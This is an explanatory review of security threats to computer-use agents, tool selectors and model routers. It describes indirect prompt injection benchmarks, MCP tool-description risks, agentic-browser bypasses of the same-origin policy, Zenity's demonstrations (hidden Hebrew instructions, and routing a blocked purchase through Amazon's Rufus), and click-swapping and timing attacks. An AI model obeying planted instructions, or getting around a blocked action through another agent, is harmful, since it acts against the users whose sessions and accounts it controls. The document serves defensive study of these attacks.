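# Security of computer-use agents, tool selection and routing in multi-agent LLM systems

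## What are computer-use agents, tool selectors and routers?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer as a person does, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. A language model that accepts images gets a screenshot, proposes a click or some typing, gets a new screenshot, and repeats this until it has finished the task. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works only inside a web browser.

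*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent more broadly, as a system that takes in inputs from its environment, keeps state over many turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or other agents. A chatbot that only answers questions does harm mostly when a person acts on a bad answer, whereas an agent can cause harm without a person acting on its output.

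In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model that could return the coordinates of a point in a screenshot. Willison, a software developer and blogger, pointed out that earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not do this, so they could not reliably identify where to click. Two years later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer developers a documented way to build computer-use agents.

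Companies that build products on these agents add software around them. Some of it picks the agent for a task, some picks the tools or the model, and some only forwards traffic. Engineers call nearly all of it a "router", although these differences matter a good deal for security.

### One turn of the loop

Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use tool*, describes the cycle. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and the set of available actions. The current version has 17 actions, including screenshot, left_click, type, scroll and zoom. The model replies with one or more proposed actions in a structured format. The application carries them out in a container or virtual machine, then calls the model again with the result of each. The loop ends when a reply proposes no further action, or when it reaches a limit the developer has set. Google documents much the same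 cycle for its own computer-use model.

The model only produces text that names an action, and the application decides whether to carry it out. A confirmation prompt or a list of permitted actions has to take effect after the model proposes an action and before the application executes it.

Newer designs make the gap harder to police. Claude can return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a final screenshot, and the application runs them in order. Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm important actions to check before each one, because a batch can complete a multistep action in one turn. OpenAI describes the same loop, but for GPT-6 Astra it recommends letting the model write code that drives the interface, so one call may contain loops and conditions. A rule written for single clicks is of little use for checking such a program.

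A tool call is the structured proposal that a model sends back, containing the name of a function and the arguments to run it with. To send a message, an assistant may propose send_email with a recipient, a subject and a body. Anyone who reads that call in a log can tell what it will do, and a simple rule can block recipients outside the company. A computer-use agent doing the same job proposes click(450, 320), which presses the left mouse button 450 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 320 from the top. Without the screenshot, someone reading the log can't tell whether the click lands on Send, Delete or an advertisement.

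Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents*, write each step of such an agent as a tuple:

t = (s, h, a, p)

Here s is the screenshot, h the history of earlier actions, a the type of action (click, type, scroll) and p the pair of pixel coordinates. A security filter that receives only a and p can't determine what the action will do, because that depends on what is on the screen. Even s may be out of date, since the page can shift after the screenshot is taken. To deal with this, one of OpenAI's sample programs permits a click only inside the bounding box of one particular control, and checks the position again immediately before the click. This works because the sample page has only one permitted control, but on an ordinary desktop nobody can define the boxes in advance.

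Engineers call the step from an intention, such as "press Save", to the right coordinates grounding.

### Tools that describe themselves

Many assistants use clicks for some tasks and named tools for others. They often connect to named tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a program offer tools to a language model. According to the July 2026 announcement of the current version, MCP's main development kits get close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

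The client, which is the application around the model, asks a server for its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally lists the arguments the tool accepts. The client gives this information to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the name and arguments to the server and passes the result back to the model. *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that governs this exchange, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the conversation. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call.

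The name and description together form the tool document, which is unusual from a security point of view because it is both documentation and model input. The server's operator writes it. Names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool named "search", and the specification warns against relying on the server's own name to tell them apart. The list of tools may also change. A server can attach annotations, such as a hint that a tool only reads data, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so they do little to help a client decide whether to trust the server.

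One of the hints marks whether a tool deals with an open world of outside parties, as a web search does. In a March 2026 post, Model Context Protocol (2026) advised regarding anything a tool treats as external as a potential source of untrusted content.

Asking for consent before each tool call does not cover the whole risk. *Jumping the line* (2025), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that tool descriptions enter the model's context before any tool runs, so a malicious server can influence the model even if nobody ever calls its tools. Such a server can also reach other servers with no direct channel to them, by instructing the model to relay messages. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warns of a more traditional risk, that some implementations pass an attacker's input, without appropriate constraints, to places where code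 runs.

### Four components that share a name

*Outcome-Aware Tool Selection for Semantic Routers* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "semantic router" that inspects each request on its way to a model. It may choose the model, assign the request to a pool of machines by prompt length, limit the rate of requests, and choose which tools to attach. Because one program can do several jobs that fail in different ways, it is more useful to name a component by the decision it makes.

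| Component | What it decides | What it reads | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool selector | Which tools the model is offered, or which one runs | The request and the tool documents | The set of actions open to the agent |
| Model router | Which language model answers a request or performs a step | The request, and sometimes the screenshot and a small model's confidence | The skill and the safety training behind that step, and its cost |
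| Agent router (orchestrator) | Which agent receives a task | The task and the descriptions of the available agents | Who acts, and with which tools and logins |
| API router (gateway, proxy) | Where to forward a request for a model | All the requests and responses that it forwards | Any part of either |

The four together make up the routing layer.

Tool selectors exist because tool catalogues have grown too large to sensibly give a model in full. Chen and colleagues test theirs on collections of 199 and 2,413 tools. They put the usual time budget for selection at 5 to 10 milliseconds, which is too short to consult a language model, since that would take 500 to 2,000 milliseconds. Production selectors typically score each tool by how closely its description resembles the request. The formal objective is to choose at most K tools that maximise the expected quality of the model's answer within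 the time allowed, and it does not account for whether the tool descriptions are honest.

The main reason to use a model router is to save money. Liu and colleagues estimate that a 20-step task feeds a model about 400,000 tokens, the small units into which models break their input, and many of the steps are trivial, such as clicking a large Submit button. Their router tries a small model first and passes the step to a large one if the small model's confidence is too low. Using published accuracy figures and prices, they project savings of up to 78%, but they did not measure this on a running agent. The router's inputs matter for security because it judges difficulty partly from a 100-by-100-pixel crop of the screen around the proposed click. Whoever designed the web page therefore supplies some of the information the router uses to choose a model.

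An agent router assigns whole tasks, and each assignment also passes on authority, since the receiving agent may have its own tools and logins. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe how this can weaken human approval. The approval screen can show the first agent's general intention while a second agent calls a payment service and a third modifies a financial database. A generative model produced their initial list of threats and experts then trimmed it, so the list is better read as a set of possible failures than as a record of actual incidents.

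The API router makes the simplest decision of the four but has the widest access, because the user's words, the screenshots and the model's replies, including tool calls, all pass through it. MCP gateways do a similar job between the client and the tool servers. Since the July 2026 version of MCP, a request over HTTP must carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse a tool without reading the message body. The arguments are only in the body unless the server marks one to be copied into a header. A gateway that reads only the headers may therefore detect that a payment tool is in use but be unable to identify the recipient.

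### An invoice in the inbox

For example, a user might ask an assistant to pay the roofer's invoice that arrived this week. The agent router compares the request with the descriptions of the available agents and gives the task to a browser agent, because the mailbox and the bank both have websites. The tool selector attaches a few tools, perhaps one that searches mail and one that reads PDF files. The browser agent opens the message, finds the amount and the account number, goes to the bank's site, fills in the form and presses Confirm. The model router picks a model for each click, a cheap one for obvious buttons and a stronger one for a crowded page. The API router carries every model call, including screenshots that show the invoice and the user's bank balance.

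Only some of what these components read comes from people entitled to direct the assistant. Those people are the user, who writes the request, and the company that runs the assistant, which writes its standing instructions and configures the routing layer. Outside developers may have written the tool documents, and outside providers may have written the agent descriptions. The invoice could come from anyone who knows the user's address. Website owners, sometimes together with advertisers, control what appears on their pages. The operator of the API router could alter all of this material in transit.

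A model produces its next action from its context, a single body of text and images that contains both trusted and untrusted text. The user's request, the tool documents and the picture of the invoice are all there, with no hard boundary between them. An invoice is especially hard to handle because it legitimately consists of instructions to pay a given sum into a given account by a given date. The user wants the agent to follow those instructions, so a rule to ignore every instruction found in an email would be safe but would make the task impossible.

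### Injection, the confused deputy and attack success rates

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the agent reads, so that the agent takes them for its user's. It is called "indirect" because the attacker has no access to the conversation and only needs to get text or an image in front of the agent. In the invoice example, a line on the bill telling the agent to forward the rest of the mailbox is an injection, whereas a false account number on an otherwise normal bill is ordinary fraud that might also fool a human clerk. Anthropic warns developers that Claude will sometimes follow commands it finds in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions. OpenAI's guidance is that text in a page or document cannot grant permission, but developers have to enforce this rule because it is not built into the models.

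A much older case shows more clearly why such an attack is worthwhile. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

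A confused deputy is a program that holds authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks it. The browser agent closely fits this description because it works inside the user's logged-in sessions, which the sender of the invoice cannot access. When the agent presses Confirm, the bank receives the request from a valid session and pays. In a visual form of the problem, the button the agent presses is not what the agent took it to be. Hardy's remedy, as his subtitle "or why capabilities might have been invented" suggests, is the capability, a reference to a resource that carries the permission to use it. A user who wants output in a file must then hand over a permission that the user actually has. This is harder to apply to an agent, because the compiler received the file name in a slot meant for file names, while an agent receives its user's wishes and a stranger's text in the same context,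 making it much less obvious where to attach the permission.

Researchers measure these attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, but each study chooses what counts as a success and as an attempt. In the invoice case, success might mean that the agent opened a malicious link, that it proposed a payment, or that the money left the account. Chu reports 98.2% "injection success" for MINJA, an attack that plants entries in an agent's memory. That figure measures how often the entries are planted, and the share of cases in which the agent later does something harmful could be much lower.

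Attack success rates also depend on how attempts are counted. An attack that works one time in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, so a study can accurately report 10% or 65% for the same agent and attack. A clumsy agent may also look safe because it gets lost before it reaches the poisoned page. The attacker's effort varies too. Some studies replay a fixed set of texts, while others use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The tested system may also differ from the one people use. For example, Anthropic runs classifiers by default that scan screenshots for injections, but customers can ask to have them turned off, so tests with and without the classifiers are tests of different systems.

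Small samples leave wide uncertainty. If none of 50 attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Comparisons are more reliable within one study that tests several agents against the same attacks and uses the same definition of success. Reported rates also rarely cover attacks that build up across sessions. Chu classified 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests them. A low attack success rate on existing benchmarks is therefore no evidence that an agent would resist an instruction that stays in its memory for a month until the next invoice arrives.

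## How can content on the screen hijack a computer-use agent?

An attacker can plant an indirect prompt injection wherever strangers can add text or pictures, such as product listings, forum threads, chat messages, emails, shared folders and adverts. An agent may read any of these during an ordinary task.

### From a line of text to a click

In the invoice example, the model receives the planted line about forwarding the mailbox as part of a screenshot. It converts the screenshot into numbers and computes its next action from these and the user's request. If the planted line influences this computation enough, the model clicks Forward, and the application acts on that click in the user's own mailbox.

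Developers train computer-use models to act on text they read on the screen, because an agent that ignored "Enter your postcode" could not complete a checkout. The model has to work out from wording and position which text belongs to the user's task, so on-screen content can hijack it without any component malfunctioning in the usual sense.

A screenshot omits much of the information that would help an agent tell where content came from. The browser records which server sent the advert and which sent the article, but the screenshot contains only pixels. An attacker's image of a system dialog can look identical to a genuine one. The address bar, when visible, identifies the site but not who wrote a particular comment on it. Labelling the whole screenshot as untrusted wouldn't help much, because it also contains the amount the user wants the agent to pay.

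Some agents read a page's underlying code, either instead of a screenshot or alongside one. The code gives them more structure, but it also includes text that no person would see, such as instructions in white letters on a white background (Fortune, 2025). *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examined seven browsers and extensions with built-in agents and found that every agent had access to page text that the user had scrolled out of view. Two of the products, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension, also picked up hidden page elements. A user watching the screen may therefore see nothing odd until the agent acts.

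Planted text also stays in the agent's context after the agent leaves the page. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes how these browsers keep a history of the user's instructions and the agent's observations and responses at each step, which serves as context for later steps. Something the agent read on a shopping site can still be in that context when it opens a bank's website.

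### When do agents follow the planted text?

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents obey instructions that are plainly visible on a page. It has 306 test cases, set in working imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. In each case the user asks for something harmless, such as help with buying the cheapest pair of glasses, but the page also contains an attacker's instructions, such as to find a file with bank details on the computer and copy them into a form. These instructions appear in a pop-up on the shopping, travel and news sites, and as a chat message or an email on the other two. The attacker knows neither the user's request nor the agent's design. A person would usually notice such text, so the benchmark covers cases where users hand over a task and stop watching.

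About 72% of the cases need access to the computer itself, and the rest need only a browser. Cao and colleagues ran two Claude models as full computer-use agents in Anthropic's framework, and six models as browser agents in the open-source framework Browser-Use. The models range from OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Three language models decided by majority vote whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it. Their verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions.

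The table shows some of the results. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of cases in which the agent attempted the attacker's task, and the second is the percentage in which the agent completed it.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
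| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
| GPT-4o, browser | 100 / 87.7 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 49.1 | 66.7 / 60.0 | 45.0 / 40.0 |
| GPT-5, browser | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |

Cao and colleagues credit the lower rates of the computer-use agents to Anthropic's protections, which the Browser-Use framework lacks. That explanation is plausible for the pop-ups, but the two groups of agents faced different cases, and the computer-use cases required the agent to do more. On Messenger, Claude 3.7 Sonnet even completed more of the attacks inside the protected framework (46.2%) than outside it (16.7%). The gaps between the browser figures for Messenger imply only about ten cases, so a rerun might well change those figures a lot.

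An agent is much more likely to attempt a planted task that fits the user's own task. On the email site, Cao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. An instruction to send something looks like part of the job when the agent is writing replies. Cao and colleagues explain the low rates of the Claude computer-use agents on BBC News in a similar way, since the user there only wants a news summary and pop-ups are unusual on that site. That can't be the whole explanation, because the browser agents attempted nearly every attack on the same site.

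Cao and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the agents' standing instructions, which lowered the rates for some combinations of model and site and raised them for others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet explicitly recognised the attack in 64.4% of the Booking cases, but the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 16.7%. On email, both models recognised it in fewer than 16% of cases.

### Attempting and completing

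Cao and colleagues also tried UI-TARS, a model fine-tuned for computer use. It was susceptible to the planted text but lacked the skill to complete the malicious tasks, so the attack's success rate alone would make it look safe.

Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) designed the tests in *RedTeamCUA* around this difference. They connected a virtual Ubuntu desktop to private copies of three web services: the file-sharing service ownCloud, a forum modelled on Reddit, and the chat program RocketChat. In this sandbox, an attack can begin on a web page and do damage on the computer, or send a file from the computer to the web, without harming anyone. The attacker may write only where ordinary users can, in a comment, message or shared file. The attacker can't see the user's request but can guess it from the page, since someone who sends an agent to a thread about installing a program probably wants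 to install it. The planted text then presents the harmful step as a requirement for the installation.

The benchmark combines nine ordinary tasks with 24 attacker goals, which involve stealing files, damaging data or disabling services. Each pair has four variants, because the user's request can be vague or detailed and the injection can be in plain language or code. This makes 864 cases. A script measures attack success by checking the state of the machine afterwards, for instance whether a file is gone. A language model measures attempts by reading the record of the agent's steps and judging whether the agent pursued the attacker's goal. In the main test, Liao and colleagues started each agent on the page with the planted text, because GPT-4o often failed to find it. They ran every case three times and counted the attack as successful if any run succeeded, so their success rates are higher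 than they would be with single runs.

GPT-4o attempted the attacker's task in 92.5% of cases and completed it in 66.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a computer-use agent, attempted it in 64.4% and completed it in 42.9%. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, had the lowest rates, at 14.1% and 7.6%. It pauses for approval before critical actions and when it detects a possible injection, and for these rates Liao and colleagues assumed that the user would then stop the attack. When they simulated a user who approves everything, Operator's rates rose to 47.8% and 30.9%.

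The file-theft cases show most clearly why the two measures differ. No agent completed a theft on ownCloud or the forum, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a computer-use agent, attempted one in 53% of the ownCloud cases and 72% of the forum cases. Deleting a system folder takes one command, whereas a theft requires the agent to find the file, open the right site and upload or post the contents. The agents failed because they lacked the skill to do this, not because they refused, and developers are working hard to improve that skill.

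Liao and colleagues then tested what happens with more capable agents. They took 50 cases in which the attacks had worked best and made each agent start from the beginning of the task, so that it had to find the page with the injection by itself. The outcomes for four Claude models, from manual inspection, were:

| Model and release date | Never reached the page | Ignored the injection | Tried but failed to finish | Detected the injection | Completed the attack |
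|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 15 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 24 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 |

Of the 25 attacks that failed against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22 failed because the agent got lost or couldn't finish. Opus 4.5 rarely had either problem, and the attack success rate rose to 83%. Opus 4.6 never had them, and it flagged the injection in half the cases and carried out the attack in the other half. Greater skill therefore removed an accidental protection, and the success rate fell again only because of better recognition of attacks. These percentages don't estimate the risk in everyday use, because Liao and colleagues picked the 50 cases for their high attack success rates. The conference abstract of *RedTeamCUA*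 gives 50% as the highest end-to-end rate because it predates the tests of the newer models.

Several add-on defences also performed poorly on the same 50 cases. The best detector Liao and colleagues tried caught only 30% of the injections. With a warning in the agent's instructions, attacks still succeeded about 50% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and against Operator without its checks. Neither benchmark includes a model newer than Opus 4.6.

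### Pictures without words

All of these attacks use words that a person or a text filter could in principle read. *MIP against Agent* (2025), by Aichberger and colleagues, describes malicious image patches, which contain no readable text. A patch looks like an ordinary picture to a person, but the attacker has altered its pixels slightly so that processing the picture pushes the model towards an action the attacker chose. Finding the right alterations usually requires access to the target model or a similar one, which an attacker doesn't need to post malicious text on a forum.

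Aichberger and colleagues point out that an image that fools a model on its own may fail against an agent that operates a whole desktop, because the agent has additional components and constraints that the attacker doesn't control. Cao and colleagues mention a related attack, WebInject, which alters pixels as a web page renders, but its tests cover only a single action and not the damage that could follow. The evidence for wordless attacks is weaker than for written ones, but a defence that extracts text from screenshots and searches it for commands would miss a wordless attack.

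### One agent across many sites

The damage a hijacked browser agent can do depends on which sites it can reach. According to the University of Washington, browsers have used the same-origin policy to separate websites from each other since 1995. An origin is a page's protocol, domain name and port, so it roughly corresponds to a website. If a user has a malicious site open in one tab and a bank in another, the policy prevents code on the malicious site from reading or changing the bank's page. It also applies when one site embeds another in a frame, as most sites do with adverts.

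The policy restricts what pages can do to each other, but the agent can read, type and click on both the malicious site and the bank's site, much as the user can. An attacker can therefore put an instruction on the malicious site that tells the agent to copy something from the bank's site or press a button there. The browser still enforces the policy between the two pages, but the information travels through the agent, which is again a confused deputy. Google, whose Chrome browser has such an agent, acknowledges that a compromised agent with unrestricted access to sites would effectively bypass the isolation between them.

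In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner at the University of Washington tested how far this applies to real products. They built harmless test pages on separate domains and asked each agent what it could see and do. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, in which it operates pages itself.

| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks | Reads masked passwords |
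|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in logged-in mode |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
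| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

One attack needs an agent that can both read across sites and write to a page. A user visits the attacker's page, which contains a frame from another site. The attacker has added text instructing any agent that summarises the page to include the frame's contents and enter the summary in a form. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads both sites and fills in the form, which automatically sends the data to the attacker. Many sensitive sites forbid other sites to frame them, which limits this version. The reverse version, in which a malicious advert in a frame steals from the page around it, is more worrying.

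Roesner and Kohlbrenner got both versions to work on their test pages with Atlas in Agent Mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the necessary access, but refused when asked to do what the page instructed. The test was very simple, and they did not try to develop sophisticated injections. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't contain a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The study is therefore strong evidence of what the agents can reach, but much weaker evidence of how easily a stranger could take control of them.

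A restriction built into the browser protects better than one trained into the model. In Firefox, the agent learns about a page only when the user presses a "Summarize page" button, and the text it receives leaves out the frames. No injection can make a model reveal text that it never received. Claude for Chrome, by contrast, can run its own JavaScript inside any page or frame, and only the model's judgement and its safety rules determine what that code does. Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that when an agent has broad access, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. In December, Nolan (2025) reported that OpenAI itself expects some attack methods against AI browsers to persist.

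An agent's memory can also carry information from one site into its answers about another. After tests with pages about a fictional Alice, Comet could list seven animals she likes, drawn from different pages and past conversations. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest that a fake bank site could exploit this by displaying a false telephone number, which the agent might repeat weeks later when the user asks for the bank's number. This attack would not need an injected instruction, but they did not demonstrate it in full.

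Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports working attacks of the same general kind, including data theft, but doesn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. Its main recommendation to developers is to extend the same-origin policy to the agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's paper recommends that users avoid these browsers for now, while their website for the study only advises caution.

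### A blocked purchase and a second assistant

In August 2026 the security company Zenity presented attacks on real services at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp* describes the main one. The researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on the social network X. The page behind the link contained hidden instructions to open the user's logged-in WhatsApp session and send a message to every contact. Atlas did so, and the message invited each recipient to sign up too. The attack did not exploit a flaw in WhatsApp or break its encryption.

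The attack got past Atlas's protections for several reasons. The filters looked for threats in English, but the instructions were in Hebrew, as NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts* reports. The page also described the agent's setting as a test environment with fake WhatsApp users. Finally, the researchers mixed the malicious task with the user's real one, which Zenity calls "intent collision". Cao and colleagues measured much the same effect when the user's task was to write replies.

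SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also covers Zenity's attack on Claude's Chrome extension. The victim receives an email with invisible instructions and asks Claude to summarise the latest messages. Claude then loads a harmless-looking script that runs in the victim's open sessions, where it can copy the inbox and share the victim's Google Drive files with the attacker. The researchers also took over Slack and X accounts by starting a sign-in or password reset and having the agent watch Gmail for the verification code. Anthropic classified the report as "informative".

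Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in alarming results, and a demonstration doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed. The researchers said, however, that Atlas had the strongest protections of the products they examined. SecurityWeek describes the findings as unpatched, but in The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that an update earlier in the year had addressed the issue. OpenAI had already scheduled Atlas to be withdrawn on August 9, four days after the presentation, and says the same protections now cover browsing in its new ChatGPT app.

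In Zenity's other demonstration against Atlas, the agent put a tablet computer in a logged-in Amazon customer's cart and added the attacker's shipping address, but OpenAI's controls stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. According to NDTV, the researchers hadn't hacked Rufus or injected anything into it. Rufus acted on what appeared to be a normal request from the account's owner.

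OpenAI's control covered only purchases that Atlas attempted itself, so it did not apply when Atlas typed a request into Rufus's chat box. Rufus could verify that the request came from a valid session but could not detect that it originated on a stranger's web page. Each assistant's step was defensible on its own, but the order still went through. To prevent this in the browser, OpenAI would have to anticipate every other agent that Atlas might ask for help. Amazon could prevent it more simply by requiring the cardholder to confirm, outside the browser session, any order to a new address, whichever assistant placed it.

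## What if the agent clicks something other than what it sees?

An agent trying to do what its user asked can still cause harm if its click lands on a different control from the one it chose. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a distinct security problem. Liu and He also led the work on model routing for computer-use agents described earlier.

In their definition, a model receives a screenshot s′ and returns an action with a pair of coordinates. A visual confused deputy event occurs when

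e_actual ≠ e_perceived

Here e_perceived is the element the model meant to click, and e_actual is the element at those coordinates on the real screen. The prime on s′ indicates that the picture the model receives may differ from the real screen.

Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file because a user had named that file. In the visual version, the agent works out the target from pixels and may get it wrong even if nobody names the wrong button. The definition therefore covers accidents as well as attacks, which stretches Hardy's term somewhat. Liu and colleagues give three possible causes: the model misjudges the position of a control, someone alters the screenshot before the model receives it, or the screen changes before the click arrives.

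### How often do agents miss?

Liu and colleagues call grounding errors the dominant cause and state that 56.7% of computer-use actions miss their target. They cite *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which doesn't measure how often actions miss. Jia and colleagues gave agents 361 tasks in ordinary desktop programs and recorded whether they finished each task, how well they judged when to use a tool, and how many steps they took. The best single model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 43.3% of the tasks when it had tools and up to 50 steps, so the 56.7% is presumably the share of tasks it failed.

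A task can fail without a missed click if the agent plans badly or runs out of steps. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged about 20 steps per task, so even if every failure had come from a single missed click, a miss rate of about 4% per step would explain the result (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44). Agents recover from some misses, so the real rate could be higher, but these results are not evidence that it is close to 57%.

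ScreenSpot-Pro is better evidence because it tests grounding directly. *GUI-Libra* (2026) says it has 1,555 tasks, each with a short instruction and a screenshot of up to 5120 by 2880 pixels. A click is correct if it falls inside the target's box. Liu and colleagues quote scores of 0.8% for GPT-4o, 18.9% for a small specialised model and 48.1% for the best combination of the two. They expect grounding errors to persist "for the foreseeable future".

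Those scores were already old when their paper appeared in March 2026. A month earlier, *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) listed 72.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. In October, *MHVF* (2026) listed 87.9% for GPT-5.5 in a system that crops the screenshot in stages to zoom in on the target. These figures come from different set-ups, so small differences between them mean little, but the overall change is large. Whole-task results have also improved. Liu and colleagues cite 42.5% for the best model on the OSWorld benchmark and 72.4% for humans. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies the official results for a revised version of that benchmark, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%.

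A score of 87.9% still means about one click in eight misses on these dense professional screens. *Seg2Click* (2026) reports a model that scores 94.1% on ScreenSpot-v2, which has more ordinary screens, but only 55.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro, so the remaining risk is probably greatest around small icons in crowded toolbars. Grounding accuracy alone is a poor estimate of the security risk because neither benchmark measures whether a wrong click lands on an empty part of the canvas or on a button like Delete, where it could do harm.

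### Swapping two buttons

In Liu and colleagues' ScreenSwap demonstration, agents help a company's security analysts on a shared server. A malicious tool server has compromised the agent's runtime, the program that takes screenshots, sends them to the model and carries out its clicks. The runtime swaps the images of two buttons, "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials", before it sends the screenshot to the model. The model chooses the location where it sees "Acknowledge Alert", so the runtime clicks "Admin: Reset Credentials".

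Both images consist of genuine pixels from the same program, so the altered screenshot has no odd fonts or blurred edges to reveal the swap. A filter that receives only coordinates can't detect it either.

The demonstration used a script instead of a language model. The script swapped the buttons on a mock dashboard and clicked where a deceived model would have clicked, which opened a confirmation dialog for the credential reset. A model would very likely have made the same choice, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this, and a real agent would also have had to accept the dialog to complete the reset.

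A more awkward problem with the scenario is that a runtime that carries out the clicks doesn't need to trick the model, because it can press the admin button itself. The swap mainly helps the attacker hide what happened. The log shows a sensible request, a matching screenshot and a matching click, and only a separate recording of the real display would reveal the swap. Liu and colleagues add that the click would pass for a routine error, but they base this on the 56.7% figure. If agents rarely miss, a wrong click on a credential reset is more suspicious. ScreenSwap would be more useful to an attacker who can alter images but can't click, for example through a compromised library that shrinks screenshots before the model receives them.

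### A screen that changes before the click

Agents are slow enough that the screen can change between the screenshot and the click. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks and measured an average gap of 6.5 seconds (range 3.2 to 13.2). This flaw is a time-of-check to time-of-use race, in which a program checks something and then acts on it after it may have changed.

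On the web, such a race can happen without an attacker. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an advert on the Forbes homepage that loads late and covers part of the area the agent intends to click. A human would notice the advert, but the agent clicks it and ends up on the advertiser's page. A malicious site can time such a change deliberately, without any hidden instructions.

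Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. Seven agents failed every case. They click at screen coordinates, so they hit whatever is there at the time. The other three handled layout shifts because they tie each click to an element in the page's code. The click follows the element if it moves and usually fails harmlessly if the element disappears.

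All ten agents failed when the layout stayed the same but the content changed or expired. In one case, the user wants to pay at most $600 for a ticket, but the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent decides to buy, so the user pays $100 over the limit. Liu and colleagues' definition doesn't cover this case because the agent presses the button it meant to press.

In Xu's desktop attacks, the attacker already has a program running in the user's session. In one attack, the program places a hidden window over a shop's "Place Order" button and reveals it one second after the agent takes a screenshot. Claude clicked on the attacker's window in all 45 trials, GPT-4o in 57.8% and Qwen3.6-plus in none. Xu had placed the window where Claude tends to click, and the other two models aim slightly lower, so an attacker would need to know which model is in use. Another attack, which puts a transparent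 layer over a web page, diverted 91% to 100% of clicks for all three models.

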